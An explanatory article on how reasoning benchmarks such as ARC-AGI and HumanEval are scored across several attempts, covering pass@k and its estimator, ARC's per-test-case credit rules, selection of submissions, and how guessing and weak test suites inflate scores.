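# Scoring reasoning benchmarks with several attempts: pass@k, single-program rules, accumulated solve rates and reference checks

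## What there is to score: tasks, test cases, worked examples and attempts

A benchmark is a fixed collection of problems with known answers that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence systems. In a reasoning benchmark, the problems are ones that a system should have to work out rather than merely recall, such as visual puzzles, programming exercises and competition mathematics. A scoring rule turns the system's right and wrong outputs into a number, which the public usually sees as a single percentage. Because a system often gets several tries at a problem, and a problem often has several parts to check, two teams can apply different sensible rules to the same stored outputs and publish different scores.

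The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, raises most of these difficulties. François Chollet introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as a test of how well a person or a machine learns an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 both use puzzles on coloured grids, but ARC-AGI-2 is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, reports that people need about 30 seconds for an average task in ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 in ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark replaces the puzzles with turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover, and it scores players on how many actions they need compared with people.

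In late November 2026, the best scores on ARC Prize's *Results* page were 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, shared by several models, and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, both by OpenAI's GPT-6.2. ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% through a minimal interface common to all providers and 99.9% through one that used OpenAI's own way of carrying context forward. GPT-6.2 also used a provider-specific interface for its 100%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

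### One puzzle, taken apart

The grid puzzles have worked examples and hidden output grids, which the games of ARC-AGI-3 lack. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives a puzzle small enough to write out in full. Each number stands for a colour, with 0 for an empty cell, and a slash marks the start of a new row.

| Pair | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
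| Worked example | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Worked example | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | 8 8 / 8 8 |

The puzzle never states its rule, which is presumably to find the one coloured cell and paint the whole grid that colour. The four pairs together make up one *task*. The three worked examples are *reference pairs*, and the solver sees both the input and the output of each. (ARC calls them demonstration pairs. The data files label them "train", so many papers call them training pairs, although solvers need not be trained on them.) The remaining pair is a *test case*. The solver sees only its input and must supply the output, and the organisers keep the correct grid for scoring. According to the guide, a task has two to ten reference pairs, typically three, and one to three test cases, typically one.

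An output grid is right only if it matches the stored one exactly, in shape, colours and positions. In Chollet's format, the solver builds the grid from scratch and must also choose its height and width. On the small puzzle, an answer with three 8s and one 0 fails, as a blank grid would. Some teams also track the share of correct cells, here 75%, to see how far off a system is, but this doesn't count towards the task's score. Requiring an exact match makes a lucky guess less likely to pass. With ten possible colours per cell, a 2×2 grid can be filled in 10,000 ways, and a grid of the median size Chollet gives, 9 cells high and 10 wide, can be filled in 10<sup>90</sup> ways.

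### Handing in a grid, or writing a program

A solver can produce the missing grid in two ways, and the method it uses determines which scoring rules can apply. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) calls these methods induction and transduction. In induction, the system looks for a function *f*, in practice a short Python program, such that *f*(*x*) = *y* for every reference input *x* and its output *y*. It then runs *f* on the test input and submits the result. In transduction, the system predicts the output grid directly.

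The system can test a program on the reference pairs before submitting an answer, but it may not find a program that fits. Direct prediction always produces a grid but leaves no program to test on the reference pairs. Li and colleagues therefore combine the two in a system that searches for a program that reproduces all the reference pairs and predicts the grid directly only if it finds none. A single score for such a system covers some tasks answered by a program and some answered by direct prediction.

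Chollet suggested from the start that researchers treat ARC as program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from a specification, with the reference pairs as the specification. The solver he sketched would generate candidate programs, pick the best three by some criterion such as simplicity, and use them to fill in the test grids. The system in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) follows much the same plan. A language model writes Python functions, and the surrounding software runs each one on the reference pairs and ranks them by how well they match. The software drops any candidate whose test grid repeats one already on the list, since a duplicate would waste a try, and submits the top two grids, which are scored without regard to the Python code.

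A system can also combine the two routes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system in which several agents write and test programs, and a further component, the refiner, then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate grids. A revised grid may be one that no program in the run produced.

Under the *Official Testing Policy* for ARC Prize's leaderboard, a model receives an ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 task and predicts the output grid directly, by default without code execution or other tools. These results include no program to rerun, so a scoring rule that requires one cannot apply to them.

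To see what a program adds, suppose the small puzzle had a second test case. Its input is a 3×3 grid, empty except for a 3 in the middle of the left column, and its correct output is nine 3s. Suppose also that a system has written four programs for the task.

| Program | What it does | Reference pairs reproduced | 2×2 test case | 3×3 test case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size | Finds the colour anywhere, always returns a 2×2 grid of it | 3 of 3 | right | wrong (2×2 grid) |
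| Left-column | Looks for the colour in the left column only, fills a grid of the input's size | 3 of 3 | wrong (all 0s) | right |
| General | Finds the colour anywhere, fills a grid of the input's size | 3 of 3 | right | right |
| Skip-one | Works like the general program, but treats colour 1 as empty | 2 of 3 | right | right |

All three reference grids are 2×2, and in all three the coloured cell is on the left. The fixed-size program relies on the first coincidence and the left-column program on the second, so checking them against the reference pairs would not catch either. Chollet anticipated this kind of problem, doubting that the simplest program to fit the pairs would generalise well to the test. The skip-one program has the opposite defect, since it gets both test cases right but a worked example wrong.

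### What counts as an attempt

An *attempt* is one complete try at a task. If the task has two test inputs, an attempt consists of two output grids, or of one program that produces both. Chollet allowed three tries per test input because a task may be slightly ambiguous and a test-taker may slip when filling in a grid. The second test case above is ambiguous because nothing in the reference pairs rules out a 2×2 answer. The allowance is now two, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). Another reason to allow more than one try is that language models usually produce text by random sampling, so the same model may solve a task in one run and miss it in the next.

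Attempts can also differ in whether the solver gets feedback between them. Chollet's test-taker learns after each try whether the answer was right, and can use a failure to rule something out. Moghe and Chin's system picks both its grids before getting feedback on either.

An attempt also differs from a candidate that a system considers and discards. Li and colleagues draw 2,048 programs per task in one set-up, then score two attempts. This difference affects how to read figures such as pass@k, which usually means the probability that at least one of *k* sampled attempts succeeds. Moghe and Chin use pass@2 for two submitted grids that their software selected from a larger set, but in the same paper they apply a pass@k estimator to the unselected sets of five candidates. Both uses are legitimate, but a system that selects well will look better on the version that includes selection, so a reader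 comparing two papers needs to know which version each one reports.

### Hidden tests and final answers

Programming benchmarks have the same parts under other names. Suppose the exercise is "return the second-largest distinct number in a list". The problem statement includes a worked example, such as [3, 1, 2] giving 2, and the organisers keep other lists and their correct results as hidden tests. A program that sorts the list and returns the second-to-last entry gets the worked example right, but on the hidden list [5, 5, 4] it returns 5 instead of 4. In ARC's terms, the worked example is a reference pair, each hidden list is a test case, and each program the system submits is an attempt.

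The analogy is close, but programming problems differ from ARC tasks in three ways. A programming problem states its rule in words and uses examples only to illustrate it, while an ARC solver has to infer the rule from the examples. The solver of a programming problem sees neither the inputs nor the expected outputs of the hidden tests, so it has to submit a program. A single problem may also have dozens of hidden tests, so nearly correct programs are much more common than in ARC, where most tasks have one test case and an answer either matches or does not.

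A mathematics problem with one final answer gives a scorer far less evidence about the solver's method. If the problem asks for the last digit of 7<sup>100</sup>, the answer key contains only the number 1, and there is no second input on which to test the method. A correct solution uses the fact that the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1, and that 100 is a multiple of four. A solver who wrongly believes that every even power of 7 ends in 1 (7<sup>2</sup> is 49) will also answer 1, as will one in ten of those who pick a digit at random. Telling these solvers apart requires a human or machine judge to read their written reasoning, whereas a few lines of code can compare two grids.

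### What a scoring rule has to settle

Scoring rules differ on whether different attempts may solve different test cases. Suppose a system's two attempts at the small puzzle are the fixed-size program and the left-column program, each of which produces a correct grid for only one of the two test cases. A scorer who permits *pooling*, which means combining different attempts' successes on different test cases, will count the task as solved. ARC's scoring has this effect because it grants attempts separately for each test input. A scorer who follows a *single-program rule* will count the task as unsolved, because neither program gets both cases right.

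Without the left-column program, only one of the two test cases is right, and the scorer has to decide whether to give any credit for it. Under Chollet's original definition the result earns nothing, since a task counts only when every test output is correct. The alternative is *partial credit*, which here would be half a task. A scorer can allow either pooling or partial credit without allowing the other, although the single-program rule excludes both.

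Scoring by test case gives more weight to tasks with more test cases, so it can produce a different score from scoring by task even for a system that never leaves a task half finished. If a benchmark has two tasks, one with a single test case and one with three, a system that solves only the larger task has solved 50% of the tasks and 75% of the test cases. The gap tends to be modest in ARC because so few tasks have more than one test case, but it can be wide in a programming benchmark where one problem has five hidden tests and another has fifty. Designers may also set unequal weights on purpose. In ARC-AGI-3, the fifth level of a five-level game counts five times as much as the first, because the early levels are easy and a player can sometimes pass them by chance.

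The skip-one program gets full marks if only its test outputs are scored, but none under a *reference check*, which also requires a program to reproduce the worked examples (the reference pairs). Scorers who use the check hold that a program that fails on colour 1 has not captured the rule the task demonstrates. The check doesn't apply to systems that submit only grids, because there is no program to run on the worked examples.

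Whether a model needs to succeed repeatedly depends largely on what the score is for. If a model solves a task in one run out of ten, that is enough for a programmer who can run a test suite over all ten outputs and keep the one that works. Someone who receives only one answer and has to act on it would want to know about the other nine runs. ARC Prize bases each official result on a single run, so its scores don't directly measure how consistently a model solves the same task.

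A wrong method can still produce a right answer. The left-column program gets the 3×3 case right using a rule that is not the task's, much as the solver with the mistaken belief about even powers gets 7<sup>100</sup> right. In ARC, the 2×2 test case exposes the faulty rule, and more test cases would expose more faulty rules. A final-answer mathematics problem has only one case, so a scorer who wants to withhold credit from that solver has to add a judge of the reasoning, and the judge's mistakes then affect the score.

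## Pass@k: one success among several attempts is enough

Under pass@k, a task counts as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right. Suppose a model solves a task with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent. All *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of these values over its tasks. The measure comes from programming, where an attempt succeeds only if the program passes every hidden test for the problem. Two programs that each pass half the tests therefore don't count as a success, even if together they cover all the tests.

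The formula has to be applied to each problem before the results are averaged. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) give three sample problems that one version of their model, Codex, solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per try. The formula gives the following values for these problems.

| Problem | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
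| Add one to every number in a list | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Sum the odd numbers in even positions | 0.170 | 0.845 | 1.000 |
| Decode a string whose letters were cycled in groups of three | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 |
| Average | 0.358 | 0.631 | 0.798 |

Putting the average of 0.358 directly into the formula would give 0.988 for ten attempts instead of 0.631. Extra attempts add little on problems the model already solves or hardly ever solves. A model's pass@10 therefore can't be calculated from its published pass@1 alone.

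### Estimating it from stored samples

Since nobody knows the true *p* of a task, researchers draw *n* samples, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and count the *c* that succeed. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to pick *k* things out of *n*. Of the C(*n*, *k*) possible sets of *k* samples, C(*n* − *c*, *k*) consist entirely of failures. The share of sets with at least one success is the estimate:

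pass@*k* ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

If there are fewer than *k* failures, every set includes a success and the estimate is 1.

If we treat the four programs for the small ARC puzzle as *n* = 4 samples from one model, and count a program as right when it gets both test grids right, then the general and skip-one programs are right, so *c* = 2. (The skip-one program gets a worked example wrong, but only the test grids count here.) For *k* = 2 there are six possible pairs, and only the pair of the fixed-size and left-column programs contains no success, so the pass@2 estimate is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Pass@1 is 0.5 and pass@3 is 1.

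The estimator is unbiased, which means that over many repetitions its average equals the true value. Any particular set of *k* independent samples fails as a whole with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, and averaging over all the sets leaves that probability unchanged. Chen and colleagues prove the same thing by algebra. The count *c* follows a binomial distribution, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) · C(*n*, *c*) / C(*n*, *k*) equals C(*n* − *k*, *c*), so the expected share of all-failure sets is

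Σ C(*n* − *k*, *c*) *p*<sup>*c*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *c*</sup> = (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>,

where the sum runs over *c* from 0 to *n* − *k*.

Putting the observed success rate *c*/*n* into the first formula underestimates pass@k. For the four programs, this shortcut gives 1 − 0.5<sup>2</sup> = 0.75. It amounts to drawing with replacement, so the same failed program can turn up twice in one pair. Chen and colleagues found that the underestimate is consistent and that some of it remains even when *n* is more than five times *k*. Because the gap shrinks as *n* grows, a team's model can appear better just because the team sampled more. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the estimator correctly, but then gives the shortcut's value of about 0.94 as the pass@10 for a task with 50 successes in 200 samples. The estimator gives 0.948. The error is small here because there are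 many samples, whereas it was eight percentage points with four programs.

Drawing *k* samples once and checking whether any succeeds is also unbiased, but the result is noisy because each task scores only 0 or 1. For pass@1, an estimate from 200 samples has about a fourteenth of the standard deviation of a single draw. The same 200 samples can also be used to estimate pass@10 and pass@100. This advantage fades as *k* approaches *n*. At *k* = *n*, only one set of *k* samples can be chosen and the estimate is again 0 or 1, so that end of a pass@k curve is the least reliable. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) reports curves from pools of 8 to 64 saved answers per problem, and the last point on each curve is the share of problems with any correct answer in the pool.

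All of this assumes that the attempts are independent samples from one unchanging process. The estimator does not apply if a system gets feedback on earlier attempts before making later ones, or chooses its attempts to differ from one another.

### From program synthesis to repeated sampling

The early history of pass@k helps explain why the name now covers two different things. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that turns pseudocode into C++ programs. The system could compile a limited number of candidates and run them on public test cases, but it had to submit a single program, which also faced hidden tests. With 100 trials, the success rate rose from about 25% to 44.7%. *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (2020) reported two figures for translating functions from Java to Python. At least one of ten candidate translations was correct for 64.4%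 of functions, while the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability was correct for 49.0%.

Chen and colleagues, who credit pass@k to Kulal's group, defined it as counting a problem as solved if any sample passes. They added an estimator for it and a benchmark, HumanEval, with 164 hand-written Python problems and an average of 7.7 tests per problem. The largest Codex model scored 28.8% at *k* = 1 and 72.3% at *k* = 100. The format spread quickly, and by 2022 *Large Language Models Meet NL2Code* (Zan, Chen and colleagues) could compare dozens of models on pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100. Models can rank differently at different values of *k*. OpenAI's code-davinci-001 beat Google's PaLM-Coder on pass@1, 39.0% to 36.0%, but lost on pass@100, 84.1% to 88.4%.

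Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, used much larger values of *k* to find out what a model can reach through repeated sampling. They call the measure coverage. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub software issues, an open model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. On programming contest problems, the very small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000 samples per problem. These models are long obsolete, and the figures matter here only for how the measure behaves. Brown and colleagues point out that any model that gives every possible text some probability would reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples, so a coverage figure means little without its *k*. Coverage can still distinguish models at a feasible *k*, since another family, Pythia, solved none of the contest problems with 10,000 samples per problem.

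### Whether the grader or the system picks the answer

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best of *k* samples, picked by an oracle that already knows the tests. They found that a version of Codex with extra training produced at least one correct program in 100 samples for 77.5% of the HumanEval problems. Without the oracle, it solved 44.5% when limited to the sample it assigned the highest probability.

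On MATH, a set of competition-style problems with final answers, Brown and colleagues found that the gap between coverage and the accuracy of a single chosen answer widens as sampling increases. Coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. The usual methods choose one answer by majority vote or with a second model that scores the samples, and the accuracy of the best of them rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range. Majority voting misses a correct answer that appears only a few times. It also gains nothing from a second sample. If each sample is right with probability 0.4 and a coin flip settles disagreements, a vote between two samples is right with probability 0.4, while pass@2 is 0.64.

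*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes a system for programming contests, uses a notation that separates the number of samples drawn from the number submitted. The score 10@*k* is the share of problems solved when the system draws *k* samples and submits ten of them. Pass@*k* is *k*@*k*, because the system submits every sample, and it is an upper limit for any method of choosing which samples to submit. ARC allows two submissions, so its score is 2@*k*, where each team chooses *k*.

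How much this matters depends on the pool. If a system writes 8,000 programs for an ARC task with one test case and eight of them produce the right grid, pass@8000 is 1. The estimator's pass@2 is 0.2%, the chance that two programs drawn at random include a right one. Suppose the system instead submits the two grids that the most programs produce, and the two most common wrong grids come from 30 and 12 programs. The right grid comes third, and the system scores 0. With five more right programs, the right grid would have come second and the system would have scored 1, but the estimator's pass@2 would have risen only to about 0.3%.

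In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt (2024) had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs per puzzle, then chose three grids to submit by a vote, mainly among the programs that reproduced the worked examples. The system scored 50% on 100 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, or 48% with two submissions. The 48% is close to a 2@8000 score, which allows two submissions chosen from 8,000 samples. A pass@8000 score for the same programs could only be equal or higher, because it counts a puzzle as solved if any of them is correct.

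Some more recent ARC papers report enough data to separate how often a model produces the right answer from how often it chooses it. *TraceViT* (2026) describes a model that predicts the output grid from 510 altered views of each ARC-AGI-1 task and submits the two most frequent predictions. The right grid was in the top two for 67.8% of tasks and somewhere among the predictions for 76.3%, so better choosing could add at most 8.5 points. For the remaining 23.7% of tasks, the model never produced the right grid. Moghe and Chin report a similar pattern for their program-writing system. A random one of its five candidates was right 46.40% of the time, while the two it selected scored 57.50%, about 95% of what perfect choosing among the five would score. Part of that 11-point gain comes from submitting two candidates instead of one, which would help even if both were chosen at random.

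A system allowed two submissions can also plan how to use them. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), a language model acts as a judge, reading the reasoning behind all the candidates and picking two. On one task, the candidates were based on different readings of how the rule treats the border of the grid, and the judge submitted one grid for each reading. On another, 12 solvers had converged on one wrong grid and 8 on a second, but the judge picked the only correct one, which a majority vote would have missed. Overall, the judge solved seven more test cases than voting did. A pass@k computed over all the candidates would not measure this selection skill. *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) explicitly defines its "Pass@2" as the top two of eight programs after a vote, not an estimate from random samples.

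A two-submission score can change a lot with the number of samples the submissions are drawn from. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview of the o3 model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 with 6 samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024. The estimated cost per task rose from $26 to $4,560. ARC Prize responded by requiring reported results to include cost or another measure of efficiency.

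### Variety and lucky guesses

Because only the best attempt counts under pass@k, varied attempts help a model's score. Chen and colleagues saw this when they changed the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. The higher temperature produces more bad programs, but these don't lower the pass@100 score if another attempt succeeds.

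The same property makes pass@k useful for detecting when training has narrowed the range of a model's answers. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model by rewarding confidence in its own answers instead of correctness. Under one version of this reward, pass@32 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell from 76.7% to 60.0% within 25 training steps.

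Varied answers raise pass@k even when they are only guesses. Someone who guesses independently at random on a four-option question is right at least once in *k* tries with probability 1 − 0.75<sup>*k*</sup>. A blind guess is far less likely to succeed on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

| Blind guessing | *k* = 1 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-option question | 25.0% | 68.4% | 99.0% |
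| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

Papers still report pass@k on multiple-choice tests, where guessing can inflate it. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (Le, Hua and Chawla, 2026) uses pass@8 as its headline measure, and one of its six benchmarks is GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions. Random guessing would score 90% there at *k* = 8. A model that keeps repeating the same wrong option would score lower, so a rise in pass@8 on this test may reflect better reasoning or only more varied answers. The problem affects the paper's mathematics benchmarks much less.

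They are still vulnerable to guessing, because a model's guesses are better than blind ones. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cut a model's written reasoning off at successive points and had the model finish it 128 times from each. The share of correct endings shows how far the reasoning has progressed by that point. In some correct solutions, the share stayed near zero until just before the answer and then jumped. The researchers associate these late jumps almost entirely with guessing. On the 2024 AIME, late jumps occurred in 20% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's correct solutions and 14% of Qwen2.5-7B's, but in none from the larger and newer Qwen3-32B. Discounting answers with late jumps substantially lowered the pass@k curves of both Qwen2.5 models on the 2025 AIME. The researchers expect the distortion to matter most at large *k*, where one lucky answer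 among many earns full credit.

Brown and colleagues had found faulty reasoning to be less of a problem on easier material. They read 105 solutions that reached the correct final answer on school-level word problems, and the reasoning was sound in over 90% of them. Even among problems that the model solved at most one time in ten, 11 of the 12 solutions with a valid answer key had sound reasoning. Twelve solutions is a small sample, and word problems of this kind may lead to less guessing. Scores such as CoT-Pass@k also check the reasoning, because a correct answer can come from a guess or a faulty argument.

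### When one success is enough

Pass@k doesn't show how often a model fails. At *k* = 100, a model that solves a task one time in twenty scores 99.4%, and one that solves it nine times in ten scores practically 100%. Measures such as Cover@τ show this difference by requiring a set share of the attempts to succeed. Jin and colleagues instead report average accuracy and a majority vote alongside pass@k.

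For some users, though, the failures do not matter. A proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects a formal proof mechanically, so a mathematician who can check a thousand attempts needs only one that passes. The same holds, less strictly, for a programmer with a good test suite. For these users, several attempts with a cheaper model can be better value than one with a more expensive model. Brown and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.62% of the SWE-bench Lite issues with five attempts at each, for a total of $10.80 at 2024 prices. With the same surrounding software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.70% with one attempt at each, for $51.

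Training is another such case. GRPO, a common method, has a model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. As Le and colleagues explain, the model learns nothing from a question if every answer fails. If the model solves a question in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight answers contains a success only 7.7% of the time. That probability is the question's pass@8, so pass@k measures something that training depends on.

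This defence depends on how reliable the checker is. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* reports a manual inspection of programs that had passed all of a benchmark's tests, which found that 30% were wrong for HumanEval and 60% for APPS, another programming benchmark. Generating many more tests and removing poorly tested problems cut the rate for the AlphaCode team's own dataset from 62% to 4%. Weak tests are a bigger problem when *k* is large, because each extra sample is another chance for a wrong program to pass. Tests can also reject correct programs. Of 122 problems in the AlphaCode team's dataset for which Brown and colleagues could run the supplied correct solutions, 35 had at least one such solution that failed the tests.

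Where no tests exist, a language model can act as the checker, but a larger *k* gives it more chances to accept a wrong program. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a judge that accepts 88.81% of the correct programs from one model and rejects 96.36% of the incorrect ones. Suppose those rates held for a hard problem on which 10 programs in 1,000 are correct. The judge would accept about 9 correct programs and 36 wrong ones, so about four out of five accepted programs would be wrong, even though the problem's pass@1000 would be 1.

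## Scoring each test case separately: the ARC rule and its versions

Pass@k counts each attempt as a single success or failure. ARC's rules count tries separately for each test input, so a solver can get one test case right on its first try and the other on its second. Ho, Si and colleagues (2025) give a formula for this in *ARCMEMO*. They needed one score for several runs of the same system, a language model that wrote programs for ARC-AGI-1 tasks with a memory of ideas from earlier puzzles. They call the score oracle@k and describe it as ARC's official metric, with *k* = 2.

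### The formula and a worked example

Let *T* be the set of a task's test cases, and let *G* be a group of *k* attempts chosen from the *n* available. The group's score is the share of test cases that at least one of its attempts solves:

*z*(*G*) = (number of cases in *T* that some attempt in *G* solves) / |*T*|.

The task's score is the average of *z*(*G*) over all C(*n*, *k*) possible groups. Averaging over groups first and test cases second gives the same result and is easier to compute. If *c*<sub>*t*</sub> of the *n* attempts solve test case *t*, then

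score = (1/|*T*|) · Σ<sub>*t*</sub> [1 − C(*n* − *c*<sub>*t*</sub>, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)].

The expression in square brackets is the pass@k estimator applied to one test case instead of a whole task, so the two scores are identical on a task with a single test case.

Ho and colleagues sampled three runs per setting, so at *k* = 2 they averaged over three pairs of runs. Without the memory, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 46.33% at *k* = 1, 55.17% at *k* = 2 and 59.50% at *k* = 3 on 100 puzzles. Its first three runs scored 46.00%, 45.50% and 47.50%. The puzzles are equally weighted, so the half points can only come from partial credit, where a run solved one of a puzzle's two test cases. There can't have been many such puzzles, since requiring one program to solve every case lowered scores by at most half a point.

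The small ARC puzzle shows how the rules can score the same programs differently. Its 2×2 test case is A, and its 3×3 test case is B. This example keeps three of the earlier programs and replaces the general one with a second program that always returns a 2×2 grid.

| Program | What it does | Reference pairs reproduced | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (fixed-size) | Finds the colour anywhere, always returns a 2×2 grid of it | 3 of 3 | right | wrong |
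| P2 (left-column) | Looks for the colour in the left column only, fills a grid of the input's size | 3 of 3 | wrong | right |
| P3 (skip-one) | Fills a grid of the input's size, but treats colour 1 as empty | 2 of 3 | right | right |
| P4 (highest-number) | Takes the highest number in the input, always returns a 2×2 grid of it | 3 of 3 | right | wrong |

With *k* = 2 there are six pairs of programs. The last column below shows a stricter rule, under which a pair gets credit only if it solves both cases, though a different program may solve each one.

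| Pair | Cases solved | Per-case credit | Both cases required |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, P2 | A and B | 1 | 1 |
| P1, P3 | A and B | 1 | 1 |
| P1, P4 | A only | 1/2 | 0 |
| P2, P3 | A and B | 1 | 1 |
| P2, P4 | A and B | 1 | 1 |
| P3, P4 | A and B | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 11/12 | 5/6 |

The formula gives the same result. Three programs solve A, so every pair includes at least one of them and A scores 1. Two programs solve B, so one of the six pairs includes neither of them and B scores 1 − 1/6 = 5/6. The average of 1 and 5/6 is 11/12.

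The two rules differ only on P1 and P4, which make the same mistake. Both give full marks to P1 paired with P2 and to P2 paired with P4, although no program in either pair solves both cases. The worked example that P3 gets wrong doesn't affect the score under either rule.

Per-case credit is never lower than the stricter score. On a task with two cases, the gap is half the share of groups that solve exactly one case. This gap tends to close with more attempts. At *k* = 1, the four programs score 5/8 with per-case credit and 1/4 if both cases are required. At *k* = 3, they score 1 under both rules.

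### How the published rules differ

ARC's official scoring rule has had more than one version, and the versions differ in more than the number of tries allowed. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) describes the rule of the first public contest, which Kaggle hosted in 2020. A program could submit three candidate grids for each test input, and a task counted only if the program solved all its test inputs. This rule matches Chollet's original definition. It permits pooling but gives no partial credit.

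The data repository for the second version, ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, still requires every test output to be right but reduces the tries to two per input. (Further down, the same page still mentions three trials, evidently a leftover from the first version.) The rules of the 2026 contest, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, are harder to interpret. Entrants predict exactly two outputs for every test input, and if either is right, "you score 1 for that task, otherwise 0". The final score, however, is the average "across all task test outputs". The wording makes sense if "task" here means a single test output, because under the repository's meaning a task with two test inputs could score 1 and 0 at once. On that reading, the contest gives credit for each correct output and no longer requires a complete task.

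| Rule | Tries per test input | What earns credit | Score of the four programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original definition (2019) and Kaggle contest (2020) | 3 | a task with every test output right | 1 |
| ARC-AGI-2 repository | 2 | a task with every test output right | 5/6 |
| ARC Prize 2026 contest | 2 | each test output | 11/12 |

Moskvichev and colleagues scored each test input separately in their benchmark, ConceptARC. It has 16 concepts, such as "above and below", with ten tasks per concept and three test inputs per task. They built it because one right answer doesn't show that a solver has understood a concept, and several variations give better evidence. But the score doesn't show how the correct answers are spread across tasks. The winning program of the Kaggle contest solved 70% of the "above and below" inputs, or 21 of 30. It could have solved seven tasks completely and missed every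 input in the other three, or solved one completely and missed one input in each of the other nine. The first pattern would suggest that the program either finds a task's rule or doesn't, and the second that its rules nearly always fail on some input.

### How much the choice can matter

The rules can give different scores only on tasks with more than one test case. Moskvichev and colleagues note that nearly all of the 800 tasks published for the first version had just one. The second version has more tasks with several test cases, judging by the candidate tasks that Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tried out on people. Of these, 68% had one test case, 29% had two, 3% had three and under 1% had four. Many candidates were left out of the benchmark, so the shares in the final sets may differ.

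With these proportions, about a third of the tasks have several test cases, and those tasks contain about half of the test outputs. A system that solved every single-case task and nothing else would score 68% if tasks counted equally and about 50% if outputs did. Partial credit has a smaller maximum effect. It would raise a system's score by at most about 17 percentage points over the all-outputs rule, if the system got exactly one output wrong in every task that has several.

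### Whether tasks or test outputs weigh equally

ARC Prize's *Testing systems with ARC-AGI* (2024) documents the software used for the official leaderboard. It sets the number of attempts per test pair and names the script that computes the scores, but doesn't explain how the script weights tasks. The published scores allow an indirect check of the weighting.

The leaderboard uses a semi-private set of 100 tasks for ARC-AGI-1. If a task earned credit only when all its outputs were right, every score would be a whole percentage. If each task instead earned the share of its outputs that were right, with tasks counting equally and none having more than three test cases, every score would be a multiple of one sixth of a percentage point. Rounded to one decimal place, these scores would end in 0, 2, 3, 5, 7 or 8.

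Chollet and colleagues list seven ARC-AGI-1 scores from May 2025: 56.0%, 53.0%, 41.8%, 34.5%, 23.3%, 21.2% and 17.0%. The launch post for the second version, by ARC Prize (2025), adds 75.7%, 15.8% and 10.3%. All ten scores end in one of the six digits (0, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8), which would happen about 0.6% of the time if the final digits were random. Weighting every test output equally doesn't fit these scores, because no total from 101 to 140 outputs can produce both 17.0% and 53.0%. The ARC-AGI-1 leaderboard therefore seems to give partial credit and to count tasks equally, as in the formula of Ho and colleagues. That supports their description of the formula as the official metric, even though the ARC-AGI-2 repository defines success more strictly.

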